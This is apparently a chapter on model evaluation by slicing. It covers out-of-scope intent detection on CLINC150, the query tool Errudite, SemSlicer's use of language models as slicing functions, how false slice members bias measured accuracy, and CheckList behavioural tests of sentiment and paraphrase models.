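An intent is the action a user wants from a system, such as moving money between accounts or changing the language setting. Many chatbots start by assigning each request an intent from a fixed list. Evaluators can use these intents as slices without extra labeling, because each test request is already labeled with its correct intent.

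Requests that match no listed intent are harder to collect. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) introduced CLINC150, which has 22,500 requests covering 150 intents and another 1,200 that are out of scope. Paid workers wrote all of them. The out-of-scope requests are things a user might reasonably ask, such as "how are my sports teams doing" and "create a contact labeled mom". Some were failed attempts to write a request for one of the 150 intents. Workers wrote the others in response to prompts on topics from Wikipedia, Quora and elsewhere. Only about 69% of what they wrote for those prompts was out of scope, so people who knew the 150 intents well had to check it.

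The researchers then trained several classifiers. BERT, a language model from 2018, classified 96.9% of the in-scope requests correctly but recognised only 40.3% of the out-of-scope ones. It assigned the rest to in-scope intents, so a real system would have given irrelevant answers. Training on 250 out-of-scope examples instead of 100 raised BERT's out-of-scope score to 59.2%. The highest out-of-scope score for any system was 66.0%, from the chatbot platform Rasa, which classified 90.9% of in-scope requests correctly.

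*When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (Rodrigues and Vas, 2026) tested newer models on the same dataset. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, was trained on the CLINC150 examples. It got 96.0% of in-scope requests right and recognised 58.1% of out-of-scope ones. Claude Haiku 4.5, which saw only the list of intents and no training examples, scored 89.2% on in-scope requests and 85.6% on out-of-scope ones. Their overall accuracies, 89.1% for RoBERTa and 88.5% for Claude, were statistically tied, even though RoBERTa was weaker on out-of-scope requests and Claude was weaker on in-scope ones.

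The tie depends on the mix of requests. Out-of-scope requests make up 18% of this test set. For any other share, the overall accuracy is the average of in-scope and out-of-scope accuracy, weighted by the share of each type of request.

| Out-of-scope share | RoBERTa | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 94.1% | 89.0% |
| 18% (the test set) | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| 40% | 80.8% | 87.8% |

The two models do equally well when the share is about 20%. A bank whose customers mostly ask about banking would do better with RoBERTa, at least if all mistakes are equally serious. Judging by the published F1 scores, Haiku also turned away about 160 of the 4,500 legitimate requests, compared with about 10 for RoBERTa.

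Whether a request is out of scope depends on the system as well as the text. For example, a request to create a contact labeled "mom" is in scope for a phone assistant that can create contacts. When developers add an intent, some requests that were out of scope become in scope, even though their text is the same. The number of intents may matter too. *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) found that all the large language models it tested got better at detecting out-of-scope requests when they had fewer intents to choose from. A result for 150 intents may therefore be a poor predictor of how a system with ten will perform.

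### Topic, language, length and wording

Datasets often include labels for topic or language that evaluators can use to define slices. Product reviews include the department the product was sold in, and multilingual benchmarks normally record the language of each item, so an evaluator can compare a model's performance in French and Tamil without knowing either language.

Length is easy to compute but needs a cut-off. "Long questions" could mean questions of more than 15 words or more than 40, and someone who tries several cut-offs can pick the one that makes the model look worst. Repantis and colleagues avoided this in their tests on public benchmarks by splitting at the median length, which they computed without looking at the model's errors.

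Defining slices by wording takes more tooling. *Robustness Gym* (Goel, Rajani and colleagues, 2021) describes a toolkit that first runs tools such as a named-entity tagger, which marks the names of people, places and organisations, and stores their output with each example. Filters then select examples by their text or by the stored output. Goel and colleagues call a slice made this way a subpopulation, to distinguish it from sets of altered or newly written examples.

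| Property | Example of a subpopulation | What decides membership |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase | Contains a negation, or contains "she" or "her" | A word list |
| Length | Film reviews of under 50 words | A count |
| Topic | Is about a given subject | A trained classifier |
| Named entity | Contains a name of non-English origin | An entity tagger |
| Figurative language | Is sarcastic | A person |

Goel and colleagues tried the toolkit in a three-hour session with a member of the team behind a commercial sentiment classifier at the software company Salesforce. The team had already worried about words for race, gender and religion, but they found no drop in accuracy on nine such words. Performance fell by up to 18% on some topics, which the team had not examined before. They tried 172 subpopulations in total and reported a significant drop on 12, though with that many comparisons a few would probably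 look weak by chance. The session ran on a laptop, which shows that evaluating slices takes little computing power once the predictions exist.

### What developers slice on in practice

Yang and colleagues looked at the 20 most popular text projects on ZenoHub, a website with built-in slicing where developers share evaluation results. They found 17 slicing criteria. Five came from annotations already in the dataset, such as domain, task and language. Six needed a simple computation, such as text length or the number of answer choices, and five needed a search for a text pattern, such as whether a program uses a particular code library. Only one, topic, required a machine-learning model.

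The frequencies in the survey are even more lopsided. Domain accounts for 65 of the total of 282, text length for 61 and topic for 3. None of the 17 criteria concerns negation or named entities, though both had been standard examples in research for years.

Developers probably define slices by length because it is easier to code than meaning, not because they think it matters more. Researchers' written hypotheses about why models fail look quite different. Yang and colleagues cite a study of models that judge whether one sentence contradicts another, which listed eight error hypotheses, including that antonyms cause trouble and that some pairs need real-world knowledge. Half of these hypotheses would be hard to turn into a simple program, as would 32 of the 41 abilities that the testing method CheckList covers.

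Some newer work has started to close this gap by having a language model read the examples. Moayeri and colleagues, whose skill slices separated three nearly tied models, used this approach. *EvalTree* (2025) also has a model describe the capability that each benchmark question tests, then arranges the descriptions in a tree so that an evaluator can see a score at every branch.

### Errudite: a query instead of a description

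Before language models could do this, people who needed an alternative to simple code read errors by hand and sorted them into categories. *Errudite* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019) surveyed ten papers that used this method. Each paper examined between 50 and 200 errors, with an average of 85.5, and often this was less than 5% of the model's errors. Samples of that size give rough estimates even when everyone agrees on the categories. If 30% of 50 sampled errors fall in one category, the 95% margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way.

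Getting people to agree on the categories turned out to be the bigger problem. Wu and colleagues recruited ten people who had built question-answering models, four graduate students and six from industry. All ten studied BiDAF, a 2016 model that answers a question by selecting a stretch of words from a Wikipedia paragraph. BiDAF's creators had sorted 50 of its errors by hand. One category was "imprecise answer boundaries", meaning roughly that the model found the right place but took too many or too few words. The participants read the published description and tried to reproduce the category on the whole validation set.

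Participants' definitions of an imprecise answer covered anywhere from 13.8% to 45.2% of all errors, or about 465 to 1,520 errors. One participant counted an answer as imprecise if it wasn't an exact match but overlapped heavily with the right one. Another allowed the answer to be off by up to two words at each end, which covered 22.1% of errors. Both definitions are sensible. On average, participants rated the accuracy of their definitions 4.8 out of 5. They gave only 2.8 to a category of errors that supposedly required reading several sentences together, which they considered underspecified.

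Errudite, the tool that Wu and colleagues built, replaces the description with a query. The query language has three layers:

- Targets are the pieces of an example: the question q, the passage c, the correct answer g ("ground truth") and the answer p(m) that model m predicted.
- Extractors compute something from a target, such as its length, its parts of speech, the type of named entity it contains, or how well a prediction matches the correct answer.
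- Operators such as "and", "=" and ">" combine the results.

Written as a query, "long questions" becomes `length(q) > 20`, and `ENT(g) != ""` selects every question whose correct answer contains a named entity. Anyone with the same data and the same tagger gets the same slice. A query can still capture the intended idea poorly, but other people can read the definition and object to it.

Queries also let people define slices that nobody would bother to label by hand. In a test on questions about photographs, Wu and colleagues compared an ordinary model with one built to count better. The counting model raised accuracy from 38% to 49% on questions that began with "how many" and a noun, but by only 3 points on those with an adjective after "how many" (as in "how many brownish…"). There were 14 times as many noun questions, so the overall figure for counting questions hardly reflected the adjective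 ones.

Another query selected questions to which up to ten human annotators had given more than five different answers. These questions accounted for 29.9% of the model's errors, and Wu and colleagues argue that those errors should probably not be counted.

### The distractor example

Four of the ten participants independently suspected that distractors mislead BiDAF. According to this hypothesis, the model correctly identifies that a "who" question needs a person but selects the wrong one from the passage. For example, BiDAF answered John Debney when asked who created the 2005 theme for the television series *Doctor Who*. According to the passage, Debney arranged the theme in 1996 and Murray Gold did so in 2005.

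A query for errors of this kind finds 192, or 5.7% of the model's errors. In each one, the passage contains several entities of the right type and the model chose a wrong one. Someone who read only errors would take this as strong support for the hypothesis.

The picture changes when the query includes the questions that BiDAF got right. Wu and colleagues added the conditions one at a time:

| Questions selected | Exactly right |
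|---|---|
| All questions | 68% |
| The correct answer is a named entity | 80% |
| The passage also contains other entities of that type | 79% |
| The model's answer is also of that type | 88% |

BiDAF does better than its average when distractors are present. The participants who had believed the hypothesis dropped or revised it after building similar groups.

They may have rejected the distractor explanation too easily. The last step, from 79% to 88%, is partly automatic because a correct answer nearly always has the same entity type as the dataset's answer, so the last condition removes almost only errors. The comparison between 80% and 79% also has a problem, because the larger group contains the smaller one. If 90% of the entity questions have a distractor, accuracy on the other 10% must be about 89% to give an average of 80%, so accuracy is ten points lower with distractors than without.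 If only half have one, the difference is two points. The accuracy on entity questions without distractors would show the actual difference.

Errudite can also rewrite the examples in a slice, which helps test what causes the errors. Wu and colleagues took the 192 errors, replaced the wrong name BiDAF had chosen with "#", and ran the model again. In 91 cases it switched to the correct answer. In 56 it switched to a different wrong answer, almost always another entity of the same type. In the remaining 45 it still chose the same stretch of text, even though that text now contained "#".

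In those 45 cases, the name can't have caused the mistake. Wu and colleagues conclude that distractors were responsible for the other 147. That seems right for most of them, but the test is generous. Removing the wrong answer the model chose leaves fewer wrong answers to choose from, so the model would have answered some of these questions correctly whatever caused the original mistake.

### A language model as the slicing function

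Queries can miss many examples when a slice is defined by meaning. Yang and colleagues tried to find hotel reviews that comment on the hotel's location. Searching for the word "location" found 5.9% of them. After reading 30% of the slice, they wrote a longer pattern that included "walk", "far from" and "neighborhood", and it found 65%.

SemSlicer uses a language model to decide which texts belong to a slice. The user supplies a word or phrase such as "Muslim", and the tool goes through four steps.

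1. It turns the phrase into a yes-or-no question, by default "Is the text related to Muslim?" A stronger language model, a person or both can improve the wording.
2. It picks eight texts from the dataset as examples, either at random or by grouping similar texts and taking one from each group.
3. A model answers the question for those eight. The tool can also have a model invent extra examples if the slice is so rare that none of the eight belongs to it.
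4. A smaller, cheaper model reads the question, the examples and each text in the dataset, and answers yes or no.

The 2024 experiments used GPT-4 Turbo as the stronger model and Flan-T5-XXL as the cheaper one, both long superseded. Building one slice from 6,000 comments cost an estimated $0.26 without examples, about $1.70 with them, and up to $9.56 when a person also revised the question. Crowdworkers would have cost an estimated $432. The fully automatic versions took 7 to 13.5 minutes.

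Yang and colleagues checked the tool on 26 slices for which the datasets already recorded membership. They scored its choice of members by F1, which combines precision and recall. The best version, which used examples and human revision, averaged 75.9%, and the best automatic version averaged 71.6%. Scores varied widely between slices. The best version reached 95.8% for hotel reviews that discuss price but 10.9% for online comments that mention men, and no version scored above 32.3% on that slice.

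Some of SemSlicer's apparent errors may be mistakes in the human labels. Yang and colleagues took 40 comments from slices with low precision, all marked by SemSlicer but not by the crowdworkers, and judged that SemSlicer was right about 24 of them. Those 24 included comments that mention "Pride" for the slice about gay people and "scripture" for the one about Christians. Yang and colleagues also built SemSlicer, so their count may be too high.

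Other disagreements come from vague questions. A researcher who tried SemSlicer asked for texts about gender and got many that were included just because they contained "he" or "she". The researcher wanted texts about power imbalances between men and women. Rerunning the tool for three slices on that theme took seven minutes, much less effort than another round with crowdworkers, and most of the results fitted.

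Even with these errors, the slices revealed most weaknesses. Seven of the 26 true slices had significantly lower accuracy than their dataset as a whole. The best automatic version of SemSlicer found all seven and raised one false alarm.

Newer results on language models as annotators are just as uneven. *PAIR* (2026), a study of requests to household robots, had a language model mark which of 18 skills each request calls for. On 100 requests, the model's F1 against the majority vote of three people was 0.881, while the F1 between pairs of people was 0.827. This comparison slightly favors the model, because a majority vote contains fewer mistakes than any one person's labels. *MultiSoc-4D* (2026) tested language models on social media posts in Bengali, and on average they missed 80% of the posts that people had labelled hateful and 75% of the sarcastic ones. The samples were small, with 46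 hateful posts and 35 sarcastic ones, but chance is unlikely to explain miss rates this high.

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test so far of conclusions drawn from model labels. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 language models, then used the labels to check 2,361 hypotheses, many of them about whether two groups of texts differ. About 31% of the conclusions were wrong with labels from the best models, and about half with labels from small models. The risk of a wrong conclusion ranged from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for classifying ideology. How well people agreed with one another on a task did not predict this risk.

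Careful prompt writing barely helped on average, but someone free to choose among the models and a few rewordings of the prompt could produce a false "significant" difference for 94.4% of the hypotheses where no real difference existed. Anyone defining slices this way should therefore choose the model and the question before looking at any error rates.

Speed is improving faster than accuracy. *Fast LLM-Based Semantic Filtering* (2026) has a small model answer the easy cases and sends only the rest to a large one. This filtered 10,000 documents 1.6 to 2 times as fast as the best earlier method. The paper measures accuracy as agreement with the large model, so if the large model misunderstands a question, the faster method will produce the same wrong slice.

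### What wrong members do to the measured accuracy

A slicing function can include examples that don't belong and leave out examples that do. Let P be its precision, and let m be the share of unmarked examples that really belong to the slice. If these mistakes have nothing to do with whether the model under test is right, then

measured lift = (P − m) × true lift

because the marked group is a mixture of members and outsiders, and so is the unmarked group. For a rare slice m is close to zero, and the lift shrinks roughly in proportion to precision.

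Suppose again that a slice makes up 0.5% of the data, with an error rate of 40% inside it and 6% outside. Even a language model that recognises 90% of the slice's members and wrongly marks only 1% of other examples would mark more outsiders than members. Out of 10,000 examples, it would mark 45 of the 50 members and about 100 of the 9,950 outsiders.

| Slicing function | Precision | Measured error rate in the slice |
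|---|---|---|
| Marks 90% of members and 1% of outsiders | 31% | 16.6% |
| Marks all members and 1% of outsiders | 33% | 17.4% |
| Marks 90% of members and 0.1% of outsiders | 82% | 33.8% |
| Makes no mistakes | 100% | 40% |

Cutting the false positives doubles the estimate, while finding the last five members barely changes it. False positives also inflate the slice share, which this annotator would put at 1.4% instead of 0.5%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) derives this result for content moderation, showing that the false positive rate accounts for most of the bias when the category is rare.

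The same problem arises in medicine when a language model labels which patients have a disease. A diagnostic model's sensitivity is its accuracy on the slice of patients who have the disease. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) calculated that if a disease affects 10% of patients, and the language model correctly labels 90% of the sick and 95% of the healthy, the measured sensitivity could be off by 37 percentage points.

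Dilution pulls a weak slice's score towards the average. This mostly happened with SemSlicer on the CivilComments sample, where seven of the eight slices looked better than they were. The score for comments about Black people, for instance, rose from 75.0% to 79.0%.

The false alarm came from HateCheck, a set of test sentences for hate speech detectors. The classifier's true accuracy on sentences about gay people was 70.6%, slightly above its average, but on SemSlicer's version of the slice it was 63.8%. Dilution can't explain this drop below average. SemSlicer probably also included sentences about trans people, on which the classifier was only 53.3% accurate. If it had marked every sentence about either group, its F1 would have been about 70% and the measured accuracy about 63%, close to the published 69.7% and 63.8%. A developer who trusted the slice's label would have collected more training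 sentences about gay people, when the classifier's weakness was on sentences about trans people.

The formula also fails when the slicing function's mistakes are related to what is being measured. Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) show this in *Who Gets Counted?*, where they had ten tools, three of them language models, guess people's gender or race from their names. They compared the guesses about race with what nearly 20,000 North Carolina voters had reported themselves. The true gap between White and Black voters in registration as Democrats was 52.9 points. The gaps calculated directly from each tool's guesses were 36% to 65% too small, much as dilution would predict.

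But Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a usable answer for only half of the voters. It was correct for 89.3% of those, while a traditional tool was correct for 94.1% of the half it was most confident about. Haiku failed to answer disproportionately often for older Black voters. As a result, its labels overstated the age gap between White and Black voters by 6 years, when the true gap was 4.3 years. Filling in the missing answers with a second tool removed the part of the error that came from selection, but the wrong guesses remained.

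Pipal and colleagues got within 3 points of the true registration gap with BIRDiE, a statistical correction that uses a probability for each person instead of a single guess and estimates group and outcome together. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) also had its best result on party registration with BIRDiE, which it applied to a classifier trained on a language model's labels. The method assumes that a person's name has no further connection with the outcome once race and place are known. The equivalent assumption for text is doubtful because the slicing function and the model under test use the same words, and an indirect or ironic sentence can mislead both. The slice then misses examples on which the model fails and is left with the easier ones.

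False members are simpler to deal with, because somebody has to read each marked example anyway to decide what the right answer was, and can check at the same time whether it belongs in the slice. In the example with the 0.5% slice, people would read about 145 marked examples and keep 45. Because people can throw out false members this way, it also makes sense to word the question broadly, so that the function misses fewer real ones. Finding the members it missed would mean reading unmarked examples, which is slow. With five members left among more than 9,800 unmarked examples, a reader would go through nearly 2,000 on average to find each one.

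## How does CheckList turn linguistic abilities into tests?

An evaluator who can't find enough examples for a slice can write new ones. CheckList is a method for doing this systematically that borrows from software testing. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues introduced it in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), a year after Ribeiro and Wu helped build the query tool Errudite. The paper won the Best Overall Paper award at that year's ACL, a leading conference on language processing.

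CheckList consists of behavioural tests, each of which is a set of inputs with expected outputs that checks one ability without looking inside the model. The evaluator doesn't need the model's code or training data, so the same test works on a research model and on a commercial one available only through a paid interface.

### Abilities and types of test

The evaluator starts with a matrix whose rows are the abilities the task requires and whose columns are types of test. The evaluator then writes one or more tests for each cell, leaving out combinations that make no sense for the task. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest ten abilities to begin with and expect people to add their own.

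| Ability | What a test might check |
|---|---|
| Vocabulary | "Extraordinary" is praise |
| Taxonomy (synonyms, opposites) | "More optimistic" means "less pessimistic" |
| Robustness | A typo doesn't change the answer |
| Named entities | Swapping one city for another doesn't change the sentiment |
| Fairness | "I am a black woman" isn't negative |
| Time | Someone who used to hate an airline may like it now |
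| Negation | "The food is not poor" isn't a complaint |
| Coreference | "He" and "she" refer to the right people |
| Semantic roles | Sean hurting Ethan differs from Ethan hurting Sean |
| Logic | If question A duplicates B, then B duplicates A |

The same ability, such as vocabulary, can mean different things in different tasks. In sentiment analysis, which sorts texts into positive, negative and neutral, vocabulary mostly means knowing which words are praise and which are criticism. For a model that detects duplicate questions, vocabulary includes noticing that "Is John a teacher?" and "Is John an accredited teacher?" can have different answers.

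The columns are three types of test. A minimum functionality test is a set of short, easy examples with known answers, modelled on the unit tests that programmers write for individual pieces of code. The examples are deliberately easy because a model can get complicated texts right by using shortcuts, and a sentence that involves little besides the ability being tested leaves fewer of them.

An invariance test changes a detail in an existing text that shouldn't affect the model's answer, then checks whether the answer stays the same. For example, one test replaced "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet whose writer hoped JetBlue would be the first airline to fly there. Nobody has to label the tweet as positive or negative, because the right answer is the same for both versions. If the model's answers differ, at least one is wrong. Ribeiro and colleagues counted a failure only when the answer changed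 and its probability moved by more than 0.1, which excludes small shifts near the boundary between two answers.

An invariance test also sets a minimum for the error rate. If the evaluator alters each text once and 20% of the answers change, at least 10% of the model's answers across both versions must be wrong. The test can't set a maximum, because a model that called every tweet positive would pass every invariance test.

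A directional expectation test also alters existing texts, but the change should move the answer in a known direction. When somebody adds "You are lame." to a tweet addressed to an airline, the predicted sentiment shouldn't become more positive. The test again allows a margin of 0.1, so the model passes if its positive score rises from 0.30 to 0.35 and fails if it rises to 0.45. The original tweet needs no label because the evaluator only compares the model's outputs before and after the change. Some changes determine the correct answer regardless of what it was before. If the evaluator changes "England" to "Turkey" in only one of two questions about population, the questions can't be duplicates.

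Part of the matrix for Google's commercial sentiment model shows why it helps to use more than one type of test. The figures are failure rates, the fraction of cases in each test that the model got wrong.

| Ability | Minimum functionality | Invariance | Directional expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 15.0% | 16.2% | 34.6% |
| Named entities | 0.0% | 20.8% | not applicable |
| Negation | 76.4% | not applicable | not applicable |

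The model made no mistakes on simple sentences with names, but about one in five of its answers on real tweets changed when the location did. An evaluator who saw only the first column would have concluded that the model handled names perfectly.

### Building one test from a template

The 76.4% in the negation row comes from a test built with a template, a sentence with blanks filled from word lists. Making such a test takes five steps.

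1. Write one example and its expected answer, here "I didn't love the food." and "negative".
2. Replace the parts that can vary with blanks, which gives `I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}.`
3. Make a word list for each blank. Those for this template include "didn't" and "can't say I" for the negation, "love" and "like" for the verb, and "food", "flight" and "service" for the thing.
4. Combine every entry with every other. The words just listed produce 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 sentences, and lists of 5, 10 and 20 entries would produce 1,000.
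5. Run the model on the sentences and count how many answers differ from the expected one.

Thinking of enough words is the slow part, so CheckList generates suggestions with a masked language model, which is trained to guess words missing from a sentence. For "I really ___ the flight", RoBERTa's suggestions include "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret". The user sorts the suggestions into positive, negative and neutral lists and can reuse the lists in other tests.

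Someone has to sort the masked model's suggestions, because it picks words that fit the sentence whether or not they keep its meaning. In *CheckList* (2020), the guide to their code, Ribeiro and colleagues ask for replacements for "good" in "This is a good movie", and the first five are "great", "horror", "bad", "terrible" and "cult". If a list of ten positive verbs included "regret" by mistake, a tenth of the test cases would have the wrong expected answer.

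*Beyond Accuracy* doesn't state how many sentences the 76.4% is based on, but it was probably 500. The released test files have "n500" in their names, and every published failure rate for a minimum functionality test on sentiment is a multiple of 0.2%, as it would be with 500 cases. If so, Google's model got 382 wrong. The standard error would be 1.9 percentage points, but it applies only to sentences this template can produce from these word lists. It doesn't measure how often the model misreads the negations that people actually write.

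The test writer also has to judge what the expected answer should be. Somebody who "didn't love" the food may have found it acceptable, and a test that accepted "neutral" as well as "negative" might have given a lower failure rate. Ribeiro and colleagues accept both "positive" and "neutral" when the sentence negates a criticism, as in "The food is not poor." With a template, one such decision affects hundreds of cases.

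A template's failure rate is an average, so it can hide uneven results just as an aggregate metric can. Suppose a model fails on every sentence with "can't say I" and on none with "didn't". If the list holds one of each, the failure rate is 50%. If somebody adds three phrases like "can't say I" that the model also fails on, the rate rises to 80% although the model hasn't changed. For this reason, it helps to calculate the failure rate separately for each word or phrase that filled a blank.

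### What the tests found in 2019 and 2020

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the commercial sentiment models of Microsoft, Google and Amazon in November 2019 and again in April 2020, with similar results. They also tested BERT and RoBERTa after training both on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. The table gives some of the failure rates.

| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
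|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negated criticism: "The food is not poor." | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% | 13.2% | 2.6% |
| Negation at the end: "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100.0% | 90.4% | 100.0% | 84.8% | 7.2% |
| Negated praise with an interruption: "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." | 98.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 74.0% | 30.2% |
| Negated neutral statement: "This aircraft is not private." | 40.4% | 39.6% | 74.2% | 98.4% | 95.4% |
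| Different location | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% | 7.6% | 6.4% |
| Different personal name | 2.4% | 15.1% | 9.1% | 6.6% | 2.4% |
| Random web address or user name added | 9.6% | 13.4% | 24.8% | 11.4% | 7.4% |

The commercial models did worst on the second row. The test accepts either "positive" or "neutral" for a plane that turned out not to be awful, but the models failed on 90% to 100% of the sentences. In the third row only "negative" counts as correct, so some of the failures may be "neutral" answers, which are a milder mistake than "positive".

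The fourth row is misleading for BERT and RoBERTa. SST-2 has no neutral label, so the researchers counted a prediction as neutral if the probability of "positive" lay between one third and two thirds. Both models also failed on more than 80% of neutral sentences without negation, such as "The company is Australian." Their results on negated neutral statements therefore mostly reflect the missing label.

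The two research models, BERT and RoBERTa, did better than the commercial ones on nearly every test that didn't depend on neutral predictions. They did so even though they had been trained to classify sentiment on film reviews, while the vendors listed social media among the uses of their products. But BERT failed a fairness check that the commercial models passed. The check used the template "I am a ___ ___", with a protected group in the first blank and a noun in the second. The commercial models always predicted "neutral", while BERT always predicted "negative" for black, atheist, gay and lesbian people and "positive" for Asian and straight people. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that passing such a simple check doesn't make a model fair.

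The second task was to decide whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. BERT and RoBERTa were 91.1% and 91.3% accurate on the benchmark, above the human score. Yet both failed on 78% of pairs in which an extra word changed the meaning of one question, such as "accredited" before "photographer". BERT failed on 98% of pairs that differed only in the use of "before" or "after", such as whether it is unhealthy to eat before 10pm and whether it is unhealthy to eat after 10pm.

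RoBERTa's results on two negation tests need to be read together. It never failed on questions such as how to become "a biased person" and how to become "a person who is not biased", which aren't duplicates, but it failed on 88.6% of pairs like "a positive person" and "a person who is not negative", which are. The simplest explanation is that RoBERTa treated a "not" in only one of the questions as a sign that they differ, which is right in the first test and wrong in the second. When every case in a minimum functionality test has the same expected answer, a model can pass through a habit of giving that answer rather than through understanding, so the test needs a companion with the opposite expected answer.

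For reading comprehension, Ribeiro and colleagues tested a larger version of BERT trained on SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, on which it had an F1 of 93.2%. Given passages like "Aaron is not a writer. Rebecca is.", it named the wrong person as the writer in 67.5% of cases, worse than choosing between the two names at random. When the question contained the negation ("Who is not an actor?"), it answered wrongly every time.

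The model's errors on this kind of sentence varied sharply by profession and gender. If the text said that a man was not a doctor and a woman was, the model chose the man 89.1% of the time. With the roles reversed, it wrongly chose the woman only 3.2% of the time. For secretaries the bias went the other way. The model wrongly chose the woman 60.5% of the time when the man was the secretary, and wrongly chose the man 4.0% of the time when the woman was. Because the sentence pattern was the same in all four cases, much of the apparent trouble with negation was a stereotype about who does which job.

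These models have long been superseded, and current ones make far fewer elementary mistakes, though they still aren't fully consistent. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models on groups of four closely related simple prompts, with four attempts at each prompt. The best five models answered 96% to 98% of single attempts correctly, but got all sixteen attempts at a group right only 85.8% of the time on average. If errors were independent, a model with 97% accuracy would get all sixteen right 61% of the time, so the remaining failures must be concentrated in particular groups.

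### How the negation slice hid a narrower failure

An evaluator who had only sliced SST-2 by negation would have missed most of these failures. About 18% of its validation sentences contain a negation. BERT's accuracy on them was 91.5%, compared with 92.7% on the whole set, and RoBERTa's was 93.9%, compared with 94.8%. These figures imply that BERT's error rate was about 1.5 points higher on sentences with negation than on those without, and RoBERTa's about 1.1 points higher. Differences this small would not normally worry anyone, so the evaluator would reasonably have concluded that both models handle negation.

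The two models also look alike on the slice. The validation set has 872 sentences, so the slice has about 160, and the models' scores differ by about four sentences. But on the written test with the negation at the end, BERT failed 84.8% of the cases and RoBERTa failed 7.2%. Ribeiro and colleagues say that both models fail simple negation tests, but the evidence is much stronger for BERT. Apart from negated neutral statements, where the failures are mostly due to the missing label, RoBERTa had a high failure rate only on interrupted negation.

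The change of subject, from films in the training sentences to airlines in the test sentences, can't be the main reason the models failed on negation, because it did little harm when there was no negation. On short airline sentences with a clearly positive or negative word and no negation, BERT failed on none and RoBERTa on 0.2%.

The more likely explanation is that "contains a negation" is too broad a slice. In *An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora*, Hossain, Chinnappa and Blanco (2022) read all 263 SST-2 validation sentences in which their detector found a negation. The detector also counted prefixes and suffixes such as "un-" and "-less", which probably explains most of the difference from the 160 or so sentences in the other slice. They classed a negation as important if removing it would change the correct label. The "not" in "It's not the ultimate depression-era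 gangster movie" is important because it makes the review negative. But in a sentence that describes a film as exhausting and full of "unrelenting wretchedness", removing the "un-" would not change the label.

They found that 63% of the negations were unimportant. A model that ignored all negation and was otherwise perfect would still get 63% of the slice right. RoBERTa's F1 was 0.94 on sentences without a negation and 0.93 on sentences with one. Among the sentences with a negation, its F1 was 0.95 where the negation was unimportant and 0.86 where it was important.

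On the Quora questions, the slice was even more misleading. RoBERTa had a slightly higher F1 on pairs with a negation (0.91) than on pairs without (0.90), so an evaluator would have concluded that it handled negation well. But Hossain and colleagues examined 1,000 of the pairs with a negation and judged only 2.6% of the negations important. RoBERTa's F1 on those roughly 26 pairs was 0.73, a large drop, though the sample is too small for a precise estimate. Negation also appears in only 8% of the dataset's sentences, compared with 16% to 20% of questions in ordinary English.

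Even the important negations in SST-2 are a mixture of constructions, so the slice's average can hide near-total failure on a rare construction, just as a test set's average can hide failures on a slice. BERT was wrong on 8.5% of the sentences with a negation. If it fails on 84.8% of real sentences that end like "but it wasn't", such sentences can make up at most about 10% of the slice, or 16 sentences, and they could reach that share only if BERT got every other negation right. Their real share is probably much smaller.

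Negation may need to be split into narrower categories for newer models too. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that accuracy differed greatly depending on whether a sentence expressed negation with a prefix or with the word "not", although the sentences meant the same thing.

### Selecting examples and writing them

An evaluator who selects every SST-2 sentence with a negation gets an error rate on sentences that critics wrote for their own reasons. The evaluator also knows what share of the dataset those sentences make up, and therefore how much they add to the overall error rate. Sentences written for a test have no such share. Google's 76.4% can't go into the weighted average because nobody knows how often its customers write sentences like "I can't say I like the service".

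Written test sentences are most useful when real examples are rare. An evaluator can produce 200 sentences from a template in seconds instead of labelling tens of thousands of random examples to find 200 from a rare slice, and the answers are all known if the evaluator has chosen the word lists carefully. A template can also separate properties that usually occur together. Real sentences with a negation may also be longer or more sarcastic than others, so if a model does badly on them, it is hard to tell why. In a template, the evaluator can add or remove the negation and change nothing else.

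But written tests cover only what their writers think of. The template above produces no irony or spelling mistakes, and it always puts the negation before the verb. A slice of real text contains whatever people wrote, including constructions the evaluator has never considered, although the evaluator still has to notice them.

Invariance and directional tests can combine real text with artificial changes. Ribeiro and colleagues applied them to real tweets about airlines, so the vocabulary and mistakes were the customers' own. What people wrote still limits the supply of examples. To test whether changing a location affects the model's prediction, the evaluator needs tweets that mention a location, and those tweets are themselves a slice.

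CheckList and slicing functions work well together. After using a template to find that BERT fails on endings like "but it wasn't", an evaluator can write a slicing function for that pattern and run it over unlabelled customer messages. This gives a rough estimate of the share of messages in that slice and some real examples to label. The evaluator needs both to judge whether the failure matters in practice. CheckList can't replace labelled data altogether. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't suited to finding labelling errors or annotators' biases.

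### Do people find more failures with CheckList?

Ribeiro and colleagues ran two user studies. The first was a session of about five hours with the team responsible for Microsoft's sentiment model. The team already tested its model on public benchmarks and on its own collections for negation and emojis, and had fixed many problems that customers reported. The researchers explained the method but didn't show the team the tests that they, the researchers, had already written. The team thought of about 30 tests, half of them minimum functionality tests, and the researchers helped implement about 20.

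Some of the team's test ideas were new to the researchers. The team tested hashtags without spaces, such as "#IHateYou", and implied negation, such as "I wish it was good". It also suggested testing complaints that depend on what customers expect, such as a report that there was no air conditioning. In the session, the team found many bugs it hadn't known about. It already had a benchmark for negation, but its members said CheckList let them test negation much more thoroughly. They also said they would use CheckList in future.

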